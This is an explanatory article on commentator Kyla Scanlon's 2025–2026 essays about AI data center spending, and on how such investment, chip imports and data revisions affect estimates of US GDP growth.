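# Kyla Scanlon on AI capital spending and US economic growth

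## Kyla Scanlon, the 2025 data center boom and how investment enters GDP

Kyla Scanlon is an American economic commentator who explains markets and economic policy to a mostly young audience in essays and short videos. In a series of essays that began in August 2025, she described a US economy in which spending on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the share prices tied to that spending, made up for weakness elsewhere. Economic data can test her claims that AI investment was sustaining growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, and that an economy so dependent on a few companies is fragile. Testing them requires knowing who was spending and on what, and applying some bookkeeping rules that are easy to get wrong.

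### The commentator

Scanlon grew up in Kentucky and majored in financial management, economics and business data analytics at Western Kentucky University. After graduating in 2019, she worked for the asset manager Capital Group, but left in under two years to build a finance curriculum at a startup. She quit in 2021 to write and make videos full-time. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, gave her the label "economic commentator," according to the Wall Street Journal profile *The 27-Year-Old Economic Adviser for Gen Z* (Miao, 2024). Scanlon told the paper that her goal was economics education and that social media was just the medium.

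Scanlon is not an academic economist. In Conversations with Tyler's *Kyla Scanlon on Communicating Economic Ideas through Social Media* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she said she had wanted to do a PhD, but her professors told her to get some experience at a big firm first, and the pandemic then derailed the plan. Her essays mostly combine other people's numbers with conversations and things she saw while traveling to describe how the economy feels and why. Their figures for AI's contribution to growth usually come from a bank or an economist, so their reliability depends on the original estimate.

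Scanlon is best known for the word "vibecession". *The Vibecession*, published in the summer of 2022 when US inflation was at a four-decade high, defined it as a temporary decline in mood while data on trade and industrial activity stay "relatively okayish". The post argues that people get upset when their expectations about the economy, their theory of how it ought to work and their experience of how it does work drift apart. When enough people are upset, consumer sentiment is low. Some of them cut back, and because consumer spending is such a large part of GDP, their bad mood can help bring on the recession that the data do not yet show.

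The word led to a New York Times op-ed and then to a book, *In This Economy? How Money and Markets Really Work* (2024). The book is an illustrated introduction that also argues that economic policy should center on people because they make up the economy. Page 6 had an error about exchange rates, so Scanlon posted a video apology and offered readers a printout to tape over it. She now writes monthly for New York Times Opinion, and her Penguin Random House author page says she reaches more than a million people across platforms. Her main outlet for long pieces is her Substack, *Kyla's Newsletter*, which has over 157,000 subscribers and also carries interviews with presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks.

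The essays on AI are not a second round of the vibecession. In April 2025 Scanlon told Fortune (2025) that the word no longer fitted, because people felt bad and the underlying data were showing strain too. What she set out to explain later that year was how total output could look healthy anyway. The relevant pieces, with the dates that Scanlon's newsletter gives for all but the first and a copy of its front page gives for that one, are these:

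- August 7, 2025: *How AI, Healthcare, and Labubu Became the American Economy*, which divides the country into "Three Americas" (Labubu is a collectible toy).
- October 8, 2025: *AI Is the Market, and the Market Is the Government*, on AI, gold and governance.
- October 30, 2025: *How Bible Sales and Chipotle Explain the Economy*, on interest rate cuts, risk and the "casino economy".
- November 13, 2025: *30 Days, 9 Cities, 1 Question*, a travel essay about wealth that exists in data centers and share portfolios, out of most people's sight.
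- December 11, 2025: *Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy*, on economic strain, distrust and speculation among the young.
- February 12, 2026: *Buying Futures, Renting the Past*, on speculation and nostalgia.

### What the hyperscalers bought

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, here Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets. For an AI data center, these assets are land, a building, electrical and cooling equipment, networking gear, and servers built around specialized chips, many of which are made in Taiwan.

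The four companies together spent $359 billion on capex in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). That is nearly a twelvefold rise, or about 28 percent a year compounded. All US business investment, which includes buildings, equipment and software, was about $4.3 trillion a year at the time, so the four companies' spending equaled roughly 8 percent of it. The comparison is loose because company totals include construction abroad and spending such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, individual companies rarely reach this scale relative to the national economy. Axios points out that Walmart, by far the biggest US retailer, has domestic sales equal to only about 2 percent of consumer spending.

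Other counts for the same year are much higher. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, from the research organization Epoch AI, puts 2025 capex at nearly half a trillion dollars. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI includes Oracle as a fifth company. Another part is finance leases, which let a company use a building or a batch of servers now and pay for it over the following years, so no purchase appears in that year's cash spending. Companies differ on whether they include these leases in the capex figure they announce on earnings calls, so Epoch AI used financial filings to add cash spending and new finance leases for every company.

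Companies' fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a table that takes "2025" from annual reports mixes different twelve-month periods. Because spending is growing so fast, a six-month shift can change a company's figure by tens of billions of dollars. None of these counts is wrong, but comparing 2025 from one with 2026 from another shows growth that comes partly from the change of definition.

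### Where a data center appears in GDP

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. The usual way to measure it is to add up spending:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M)$$

Here *C* is household consumption, *G* is government purchases, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. *I* is private investment, which covers newly produced buildings, machinery and other capital goods, new homes, and additions to inventories. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2018, in trillions of dollars at an annual rate: consumption 13.88, investment 3.58, government 3.50, exports 2.57 and imports 3.12. Consumption was about 68 percent of GDP, and investment was between 17 and 18 percent.

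A data center enters GDP through investment (*I*), with the building counted as a structure, the servers as equipment, and software in its own category. Land does not count because nobody produced it, which is one reason company capex and investment in GDP never quite match. The accounts have no line for AI, so an economist who wants to measure AI investment has to choose which lines to add together, and the total will include computers bought for other purposes.

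Imports cause the most misunderstanding. *M* is subtracted only to remove foreign production already counted in *C*, *I* or *G*, so the minus sign does not mean that buying from abroad makes a country poorer by the amount of the purchase. When a household buys an imported car for $30,000, consumption and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change. If a US factory builds the car with $10,000 of imported parts, GDP rises by $20,000.

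The same goes for servers. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on foreign-made equipment, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. This import offset is large for AI because so much of the money is spent on chips. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) writes that net exports "weighed on growth" in the third quarter of 2026 as chip imports surged. The phrase is standard but a little misleading, because the imports canceled part of an investment figure that would otherwise have been too high.

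### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

A category's share of GDP measures how big it is. Its contribution to growth measures how much of the change in GDP came from the change in that category, in percentage points. The link between them is roughly

$$\text{contribution} \approx \text{share of GDP} \times \text{growth rate of the category}$$

A category's contribution to GDP growth depends on both its growth rate and its share of GDP. Rainey reports that in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate and consumer spending at 3.8 percent. At its 2018 share of 68 percent, consumer spending would have contributed about 2.6 percentage points to GDP growth. A category that made up 1 percent of GDP and grew as fast as computers did would have contributed about 0.4.

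In a slower year the small category can come out ahead. Take an invented economy with a GDP of 1,000, in which data center equipment starts at 20 and all of it is made at home:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Share in year 1 | Growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center equipment | 20 | 30 | 2% | 50% | 1.0 point |
| Everything else | 980 | 985 | 98% | 0.5% | 0.5 point |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,015 | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |

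Equipment is 2 percent of this economy and accounts for two-thirds of its growth, but it adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If equipment spending stays at 30 in the third year while everything else adds another 5, equipment contributes nothing to growth, even though spending on it is still at its record level, and GDP growth drops to about 0.5 percent. If equipment spending instead falls back to 20, GDP shrinks.

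If the economy imports 6 of the extra 10 units of equipment, GDP grows by 9 units instead of 15, or 0.9 percent. Equipment investment still contributes 1.0 percentage point, more than total GDP growth. Its contribution net of those imports is 0.4 point, a bit under half of the growth. Both calculations are correct, and a headline could use either figure.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles GDP, publishes each major category's contribution to GDP growth. In BEA's example, GDP grew 3.6 percent in the fourth quarter of 2003, and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points. BEA says GDP would have grown 1.4 percent if consumer spending had stayed flat. That assumes nothing else would have changed, but in practice other categories would have, starting with imports. Counterfactual growth, meaning how much GDP would have grown without the AI boom, is different from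 this subtraction and harder to estimate.

The formula that BEA uses is more exact than share times growth, because prices change along with quantities. For category *i*, with price *p* and quantity *q*, and with *P* for the rise in the overall price level since the last period, it is

$$100 \times \frac{(p_{i,t}/P_t + p_{i,t-1})\,(q_{i,t} - q_{i,t-1})}{\sum_j (p_{j,t}/P_t + p_{j,t-1})\,q_{j,t-1}}$$

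The formula multiplies the change in quantity by the sum of the old price and the new price, with general inflation removed from the new price. If no prices change, each sum of prices is twice the old price, so the twos cancel and the result is the category's share in the previous period times its growth.

The refinement matters for computers because inflation-adjusted levels in the accounts are in "chained (2017) dollars", which value today's quantities by reference to 2017 prices. If computing equipment now costs half what it did in 2017, 20 billion dollars of it appears as 40 billion, and a share calculated from that level is about twice what it should be. BEA warns that these levels overstate the importance of computers and other high-tech equipment to growth. Dividing one chained-dollar series by another, an easy mistake, will make AI look bigger than it was.

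US statisticians state quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. A 5 percent rise within one quarter is therefore reported as 21.6 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the latest estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is 4.3 percent, which means output rose by about 1.1 percent over those three months.

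Growth estimates also change after publication. The first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 1.4 percent. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a running list of releases, gives 0.7 percent in March 2026 and 0.5 percent in April. The annual update in September covered every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), and Brown now shows 0.2 percent. The 2.1 percent figure for all of 2025, which Quartz compared with 2.8 percent for 2024, also predates that update.

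Revisions like these can greatly change any claim that AI accounted for a certain percentage of growth. If a category contributed half a point in every estimate for that fourth quarter, its share of growth would be a little over a third on the first estimate, about 70 percent on the second, 100 percent on the third and 250 percent on the latest. The contribution in points is also subject to revision, but it does not become extremely large just because total growth is close to zero.

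## Scanlon's argument: an economy of three disconnected parts

In her August 7, 2025 essay, *How AI, Healthcare, and Labubu Became the American Economy*, Scanlon compared the US economy to a bicycle that still moves although its gears are badly out of order. Zeigler (2025), in *The Meme Economy Timing Signal*, quotes the line that the country runs on "3 broken gears that no longer connect". The gears are investment in AI; health care, where most new jobs were; and speculation on things like memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) and mystery boxes (sealed packages of toys such as Labubu).

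In a typical investment boom, the companies that are spending hire people, those people spend their wages, and other businesses expand to serve them. Scanlon complains that the AI boom was not working this way. New jobs came mostly from an industry that was growing for unrelated reasons, and people who saw none of the boom's tangible rewards turned to betting.

Scanlon attributes 75 percent of new jobs to health care and social assistance, a category that includes child care and services for the elderly. She calls it the "maintenance economy" of an aging population and describes it as essential but underfunded.

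Scanlon sees speculation as a substitute for taking part: people buy memecoins and mystery boxes to feel included in a boom they cannot afford to join. On this account, the betting is a reaction to the AI boom, so at least these two parts of the economy are connected. Zeigler tried to check the idea with Perscient, a database that tracks how often particular storylines appear in the media. Zeigler reports that stories about young Americans being shut out reliably appear some months before stories about a "degenerate economy". The chart, as the article describes it, fits this badly, because stories about the degenerate economy spiked in 2021 and the exclusion stories followed in 2024. Media coverage is also poor evidence of what young people bought or why.

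The August essay also contrasted the United States with China. In a sentence that the economics blog Interfluidity quotes, Scanlon wrote that the US had nothing to offer except AI, gambling and volatile tariffs, while China offered scientific progress and "a future that people can actually believe in". Six months later, in *Buying Futures, Renting the Past* (2026), she was less generous to China. She says it is making the same bet on AI as the US, but making it better because it is also investing in energy. However, she mentions China's high youth unemployment and concludes that no country has worked out how to support its young people.

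### The Americans outside the three parts

One reader jokingly replied to the August essay on behalf of a "Fourth America", people who have nothing to do with AI, health care or memecoins and find all of it baffling. The objection is fair, since most Americans work in neither AI nor health care. Another reader asked where defense spending fitted in.

The three parts cannot add up to a whole economy, because they are different kinds of thing. AI matters in Scanlon's account for its investment and share prices, health care for its jobs, and speculation for what it reveals about people's prospects. Speculation barely appears in GDP, because when one person buys a memecoin from another, the only thing produced is the exchange's service. Labubu toys work better as a symbol than as evidence. They are imported, so they add little to GDP, and a third reader pointed out that North America accounted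 for just 5.5 percent of the 2024 sales of Pop Mart, the Chinese company that sells them.

The largest omission is spending by well-off households. Fortune reports an estimate by the economist Mark Zandi that the top 10 percent of Americans accounted for 49 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. If consumer spending was about 68 percent of GDP, as it was in 2018, their purchases equaled about a third of GDP. Fortune also says that record share prices encouraged wealthier people to spend. To the extent that AI drove those prices, the boom reached the wider economy through rich people's portfolios. According to a reader's summary under Zeigler's article, Scanlon herself told Bloomberg Businessweek that spending was robust mainly because of the wealthiest Americans.

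Other economists focus on this division and describe a K-shaped economy, in which one group's fortunes rise while another's fall. In EconoFact's *The Uneven Economy* (2026), Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union recalls that the original K was about jobs during the pandemic, when people who could work remotely recovered while many store and restaurant workers stayed unemployed. When Long wrote in the summer of 2025 that the K was returning, unemployment was low and the split was in spending.

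The K-shaped model sorts households, giving each one a single place. Scanlon sorts activities, so a nurse with a retirement account and some memecoins belongs to all three Americas. The K-shaped model is better for describing who was doing well in 2025, but it leaves out where growth and jobs were coming from, and Scanlon's scheme is more useful for that.

### Whether health care hiring is a weakness

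The 75 percent figure sounds like a statement about health care, but it depends at least as much on everyone else. Figures of this kind normally refer to the net change in jobs, after subtracting the ones that disappeared. Suppose, with invented monthly numbers, that health care hires at the same pace in two different years:

| | Ordinary year | Weak year |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 60,000 | 60,000 |
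| All other employers | 140,000 | 20,000 |
| Total new jobs | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Health care's share | 30% | 75% |

Health care adds the same number of jobs in both columns. If the other employers cut 20,000 jobs instead of adding 20,000, health care's share would be 150 percent.

Care work can also grow in a healthy economy. Scanlon explains why in the December 2025 essay *Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy*, using Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of face-to-face services to become more expensive as other industries become more productive. A factory can double its output per worker, but a nurse can't look after twice as many patients equally well. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay to avoid losing them to better-paid work, so the cost of each patient goes up.

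The same mechanism moves workers into care. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, half make one unit of goods each and half provide one unit of care each. If productivity in goods doubles and people still want equal amounts of goods and care, about 33 workers will make 67 units of goods and the other 67 will provide 67 units of care. Care's share of jobs rises from half to two-thirds, and everyone consumes a third more of both. Aging would raise care's share of jobs further.

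So health care hiring is mostly what an aging, fairly rich country should expect. Scanlon allows for that by attributing the work to an aging population. But demographics and Baumol's mechanism work over decades, so they can't explain why one industry would supply three-quarters of new jobs in a particular year. That happens only when hiring elsewhere is close to a standstill, which is the weakness the figure shows. "Underfunded" also matters, because public programs pay for much American health care, and budget cuts could slow hiring even while the need for care keeps growing.

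The December essay also treats health care as a household cost. Scanlon puts it at $27,000 a year for a family of four, with insurance costs likely to rise 10 to 20 percent the following year. The costs of housing, child care and education are also rising faster than wages. A household can therefore work in the part of the economy that is hiring and still struggle to pay for its services.

### The casino economy

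The gamblers Scanlon described in August were mostly people without much money, but by October she was applying the word to nearly everyone with power. Her October 26 New York Times op-ed, *It Is Trump's Casino Economy Now. You'll Probably Lose* (Scanlon, 2025), describes an economy of wagers "made with other people's money". Her examples include technology companies spending billions on data centers, tariffs as poker chips, JPMorgan accepting Bitcoin as loan collateral, and startups that let people bet against their own bills.

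These examples are very different. A company that builds too many data centers still owns the buildings and chips, which someone may use later at a lower price, while a lost bet on a memecoin leaves nothing behind. A tariff is a tax, and a badly designed one can do harm without any speculation. Scanlon connects the examples by claiming that individuals bear the losses while corporations and the wealthy collect the gains. She argues that Washington was making this worse by cutting Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and letting subsidies for private insurance lapse. People would then have less to fall back on if the AI bet failed, including workers whose retirement accounts hold shares in the companies making it.

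Scanlon describes three possible outcomes. In the first, AI raises productivity, tariffs happen to rebalance trade and the dollar keeps its position, which she compares to hitting several slot machine jackpots in a row. In the second, which she considers "more likely", a big AI company admits that its infrastructure is not earning a return, share prices fall across the sector, and smaller crises follow in farming, manufacturing and regions that depend on Medicaid. Each crisis is manageable by itself, but together they bring years of low growth. The third is a full economic crisis, in which an AI crash coincides with a trade war and the failure of a major bank or technology company.

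She also suggested that AI spending, which she put at roughly $300 billion for the year, might already be peaking. That was wrong, at least on timing, because investment in computers was still growing rapidly in the third quarter of 2026.

Four days after the op-ed, Scanlon (2025) wrote in *How Bible Sales and Chipotle Explain the US Economy* that the economy now felt "tradable" more than good or bad. She saw half the country heading toward recession and wrote that 40 million people might lose food stamps because of the government shutdown.

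In the December essay, Scanlon returns to ordinary people and why they gamble. She argues that gambling can look like a rational response when work no longer seems to lead anywhere. She cites the Harvard Youth Poll of more than 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 29, in which only 30 percent expected to be better off than their parents. She also describes a loop in which money worries and information overload make people think less clearly. This makes them easier to exploit, and being exploited costs them more money.

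Whether such gambling is rational depends on what the gambler needs. Someone who has $1,000, must have $10,000 by the end of the year, and can't borrow or save the difference might stake it all on a bet with an 8 percent chance of paying $10,000. The bet loses $200 on average, but it raises the chance of reaching the target from zero to 8 percent. This reasoning works only if falling short by a little is as bad as falling short by a lot, which is true of few goals. A person saving for a down payment, for example, is better off with $5,000 than with nothing.

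Scanlon (2026) argues more carefully in *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?* that the casino looks rational when people lack economic security, by which she means protection from ruin, a predictable floor, some reward for work and a believable next step. Insecurity may explain why people bet, but betting leaves most of them less secure. The essay cites a Wall Street Journal finding that 70 percent of bettors on Polymarket, a site for betting on events, had lost more than they made.

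### Growth without jobs

By February 2026, Scanlon was calling the gap between output and work a "jobless expansion," in which the economy grows but the number of jobs does not. She writes in *Buying Futures, Renting the Past* that the openings that exist are mostly in health care and data center construction. The construction jobs slightly change her August account, because the AI boom is now creating some work.

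Her main evidence is a passage by Rick Rieder of the asset manager BlackRock, who wrote that GDP growth had probably averaged more than 4 percent over the last two quarters of 2025 while employment fell. His growth estimate was too high. The latest official figure for the fourth quarter is 0.2 percent, so GDP would have had to grow at nearly 8 percent in the third quarter to produce that average. The lack of new jobs in the fourth quarter is also much less puzzling if the economy barely grew than if it was booming.

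Nor does a jobless expansion mean that AI is doing the work. As a matter of arithmetic,

$$\text{GDP growth} \approx \text{growth in employment} + \text{growth in output per worker}$$

If employment is flat, all economic growth shows up as higher output per worker, whatever caused it. In a footnote, Scanlon notes that some people blame AI for the missing jobs, but that the economist Alex Imas had found no clear sign of AI's effect yet in aggregate productivity figures. In May 2026 she still called the evidence on AI and employment mixed.

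Scanlon also cites evidence of a much longer trend. She borrows a comparison from the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip between IBM, which was the most valuable US company in 1985 and had 400,000 employees, and Nvidia, which is 20 times as valuable and has about 40,000. Ip also reports that labor's share of national income fell by almost 7 percentage points over 40 years. Most of that decline happened before anyone was building data centers for AI, so the AI boom can at most have continued it.

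The February essay then replaces the three Americas with two worlds. In the "material" world, bills are due on Friday, the commute takes 45 minutes and people need coworkers to cover their shifts. In the "statistical" world, a hedge fund manager knows other people mainly as signals in sentiment surveys and labor market data. Scanlon thinks this is why people in the statistical world tend to see AI as evolution and people in the material world see an apocalypse. She says in a footnote that she would welcome better words. The distinction describes how people experience the economy, and no statistic could confirm or refute it. But her underlying claim that output can now grow without most people taking part can be tested.

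### The argument in four premises

Scanlon never lays the argument out in steps. This reconstruction puts it together from the essays:

1. Investment in AI supplied much of US economic growth in 2025.
2. The rest of the economy was weak, especially hiring outside health care.
3. The stock market, and with it many people's savings, leaned on the same companies that were doing the investing.
4. A reversal in AI would therefore strike several supports at once: investment, share prices, and the spending that depends on them.

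Scanlon makes the first premise clearest in the December essay, which cites an estimate by the bank Barclays that AI-related investment accounted for more than half of GDP growth in 2025. The second premise combines the August figure on health care with the jobless expansion. For the third, the Times op-ed says that Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia made up over 20 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The fourth comes from the op-ed's scenarios and from a warning in the February essay that the investment boom could stop and reverse.

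The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the bicycle metaphor. If AI, health care and the rest of the economy really are disconnected, a crash in AI should leave the other parts mostly unaffected. Hospitals would keep hiring for an aging population, which would soften the downturn. For several supports to fail together, they have to be connected through retirement accounts, rich households' spending and debt. Scanlon's remark about who bears the losses suggests that both ideas could hold if these connections pass little of the gains to most people in a boom but much of the damage in a crash. That is possible, but it is a further claim, and the metaphor of disconnected gears doesn't support it.

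## Was AI investment carrying US growth?

On July 30, 2025, eight days before Scanlon published her essay on the three Americas, the investment research firm Renaissance Macro posted on X that AI capital spending had added more to GDP growth so far that year than consumer spending. The firm counted all investment in information processing equipment and software as AI capital spending. Lichtenberg (2025) covered the post for Fortune in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*. Fortune later reworded the headline to clarify that data centers had overtaken consumer spending only in their share of growth.

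The comparison reflects weak consumer spending as much as data center investment. Consumer spending is so large that it normally dominates growth, but in early 2025 it had almost stopped rising. The Economist's *How America's AI boom drives growth*, published later that year, says real consumption had "flatlined since December". Once consumption picked up, it contributed more to growth than AI investment did. CME Group (2025) reports that consumer spending grew 3.5 percent in the third quarter and added 2.39 percentage points to GDP growth of 4.3 percent, more than any other category.

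In September the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software, the category Renaissance Macro had used, made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without that category, he found, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. BEA's figures at the time showed GDP shrinking 0.6 percent in the first quarter and growing 3.8 percent in the second, according to Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*. That averages to 1.6 percent, so the category must have contributed about 1.5 percentage points.

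The Economist gives a much lower figure, attributing about a sixth of the 2 percent rise in real GDP over the previous year, or 0.3 percentage points, to data centers and to computer and communications equipment, including chips. It also cites an estimate of 40 percent, or 0.8 percentage points, that also counts grid upgrades and software.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from software, which Furman's category includes and The Economist's narrow one does not. But Furman's category also includes accounting programs and office laptops that companies would have bought in any year.

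Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, tried to allow for those ordinary purchases. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, his notes for a briefing in early 2026, he adds up investment in information processing equipment, software, research and development, and the construction of data centers and power facilities. Together these make up about 7.7 percent of GDP. They contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Bivens attributes only the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI.

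Oddly, Bivens's wider category contributed half as much as Furman's narrower one in the same six months. A fall in research spending or power construction could explain some of the difference. Or 0.76 may be the contribution over six months, not converted to an annual rate as is usual. Annualized, it would be about 1.5 points, almost exactly Furman's figure, and the excess over a normal year would be 1.1 points. That would considerably weaken Bivens's case that the hype exceeded the impact.

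The choice of months matters just as much. Furman's window includes a quarter in which GDP shrank, so there was little growth to divide by. Adding the third quarter raises average growth to 2.5 percent. Even if equipment and software had kept contributing 1.5 points, their share would have dropped from 92 percent to 60 percent.

*Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributes only 0.3 point of the 2.5 percent for those same three quarters to "AI-related sectors". Allen must be counting fewer things than Furman or subtracting imports, because Furman's two quarters at 1.5 points would average 1.0 over the three quarters even if the third were zero.

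| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Information processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | About 1.5 points | 92% |
| The Economist, broad | Computer and communications equipment, data centers, grid upgrades, software | One year, to 2025 | About 0.8 point | 40% |
| The Economist, narrow | Computer and communications equipment, data centers | One year, to 2025 | About 0.3 point | About 17% |
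| Pantheon | "AI-related sectors" | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 point | 12% |

BEA then revised the data. Brown now shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.0 percent in the second, an average of 2.0 percent instead of 1.6. If the contribution of equipment and software stayed at 1.5 points, their share of first-half growth is now a little over 70 percent, and growth without them is about 0.6 percent. The revision may have changed the contribution too, but the near-zero figure that made Furman's post famous depended on an estimate of total growth that BEA has since replaced.

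### Imported chips

Suppose, for illustration, that a category of investment worth 4 percent of GDP grows 25 percent in a year. That adds about 1 percentage point to GDP growth, which is over four-fifths of the total if the whole economy grows 1.2 percent. But if companies import 60 percent of the extra equipment, those imports subtract 0.6 point, so the net contribution is only 0.4 point, or a third of growth. Without the extra equipment, the economy would have grown 0.8 percent rather than 0.2 percent, because companies wouldn't have bought the imports either.

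Furman's 0.1 percent has this problem because BEA's investment categories include foreign-made equipment. His calculation removes spending on imported servers from GDP but still subtracts the same servers as imports.

The right size for the correction is uncertain. Bivens guesses that at least a third of the equipment, by value, is imported, and EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls the import share "an open and important question".

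The economics writer Matthew Klein is more skeptical. In *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, Klein (2026) notes that capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from under $80 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to about $150 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, in the first quarter of 2026. The increase would appear to account for about 1 point of the 6 percent rise in GDP over those twelve months, before adjusting for inflation. But Klein thinks it "far less clear how much, if at all," the spending adds to growth, and points out that company totals are hard to match to BEA's categories.

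Trade data from 2026 support the objection. Imports grew at a 12.6 percent annual rate in the second quarter, partly because of chips and other AI products, and subtracted nearly 1.7 points from growth, according to *'The economy is increasingly reliant on AI gains'* (Wiseman, 2026). That figure covers all imports, so AI imports subtracted at most that much and probably far less. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton wrote that AI investment was still making a big contribution in the third quarter, but that the net effect was "more modest" because so much of the spending went to imported goods.

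Still, subtracting imports reduces AI's contribution but doesn't eliminate it. Even if a third of everything in Furman's category, including software, were imported, about 1 percentage point would remain. That is 60 percent of first-half growth on the data Furman had and 50 percent on the latest data. If the import share were 60 percent, 0.6 point would remain, or 30 percent of growth on the latest data. Klein also concedes that the official numbers may be missing some of the activity. A fair version of Renaissance Macro's comparison would subtract imports from both sides, because households buy foreign goods too, though imports make up a smaller share of household spending than of spending on servers.

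### What would have happened without the boom

The other objection is that, without the boom, other industries would have used much of the capital and many of the workers and other real resources now going into data centers. Matthew Yglesias accepts Furman's arithmetic but makes this objection in Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*, despite the article's title.

Furman had already argued similarly that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower, which would help other industries grow. He guessed, "in very rough terms", that this might replace about half of the growth the AI boom had provided. If half of the boom's 1.5 points had been replaced, first-half growth would have been a bit under 0.9 percent on the data Furman was using, or about 1.3 percent on the latest figures. Growth at either rate would have been slow, but it doesn't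 look like a recession.

According to The Economist, higher borrowing costs hardly deter the big technology companies, because they believe they are in a race that the winner will dominate. Housebuilders are more sensitive to those costs. Data centers also strain the electricity grid, and at least partly for that reason, the average American power bill had risen 7 percent in 2025 when the article was written. AI companies can outbid everyone else for credit and power, so the boom is causing some of the weakness outside AI.

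The best reply is that other industries take up spare workers and money only if they want to expand. Bivens blames weak investment outside AI mainly on uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the independence of the Federal Reserve, and on upward pressure on interest rates from the 2025 tax and spending law. A manufacturer that doesn't know what its imported parts will cost next year is unlikely to build a factory just because some electricians have become available. To the extent that tariffs caused the weakness, canceling the data centers would have left the economy worse off in 2025, because little would have replaced them. Other investment would have made up much of the loss if, and to the extent that, AI itself was holding it back by raising interest rates and power prices.

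I don't see how to separate the two causes with the published figures, and Furman's estimate of half is also a guess. But Yglesias's objection is probably stronger for 2026 than for 2025. In October 2026 consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and Brown writes that strong growth could give the Fed more room to raise rates. In an economy running that hot, data centers compete directly with other buyers for workers and credit.

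Together, the two objections greatly reduce AI's estimated contribution to growth. In the illustration above, AI equipment's net addition was 0.4 point. If other industries would have replaced half of that, the boom raised growth by 0.2 point, from 1.0 percent to 1.2. AI's headline share of growth would still be over four-fifths.

### Investment outside AI

Business investment provides the best support for Scanlon's second premise, that the rest of the economy was weak. In December 2025, Pantheon told clients that private fixed investment was "rising only due to AI-related spending", according to *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive* (Edwards, 2025). Allen's chart showed all other investment declining, and surveys of companies' spending plans were still depressed.

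Capex growth was even more lopsided in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the first estimates, overall capex grew 2.6 percent. Investment rose 61 percent in computer and communications equipment and 7.4 percent in software and other intellectual property. Investment in all other equipment fell 17 percent, a drop that Allen called "worryingly broad-based". Bivens used different categories and also found that business investment outside AI was shrinking.

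Adrian Cox and Stefan Abrudan of Deutsche Bank wrote that the US would be "close to recession this year" without technology spending, because other spending had flatlined since the pandemic. This is a much bigger claim than Pantheon's, and the evidence for it is thinner. Their description of other spending fits other investment but not household spending, which supplied more than half of the growth in the third quarter of 2025. Bivens rejected the idea that AI alone was keeping the country out of recession, but warned that it could become true.

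Weak hiring, the other half of Scanlon's second premise, may have had little to do with AI. Michael Gapen, Morgan Stanley's chief economist, suggested in October 2025 that companies had absorbed the initial cost of tariffs and cut labor costs instead of raising prices. That would explain how consumer spending held up while companies hired so few people.

Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that housing investment fell in six of the seven quarters to September 2026 and blames high mortgage rates. Rainey says data centers crowded out home building. The two explanations overlap if borrowing for data centers helped keep mortgage rates high.

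### The growth record through late 2026

US economic growth fell from 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (the figure before the September 2026 update) to almost zero in the fourth. Government spending and exports fell, and Bivens points to federal cuts and the government shutdown. Companies were still buying computers very rapidly, so an AI boom could evidently continue while the economy hardly grew.

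BEA estimates that the US economy grew 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. Its latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), puts third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent, up from a first estimate of 3.4. Gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by adding up what people and companies earn, grew 4.4 percent, so the acceleration is probably not a quirk of the spending data. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew 5.8 percent.

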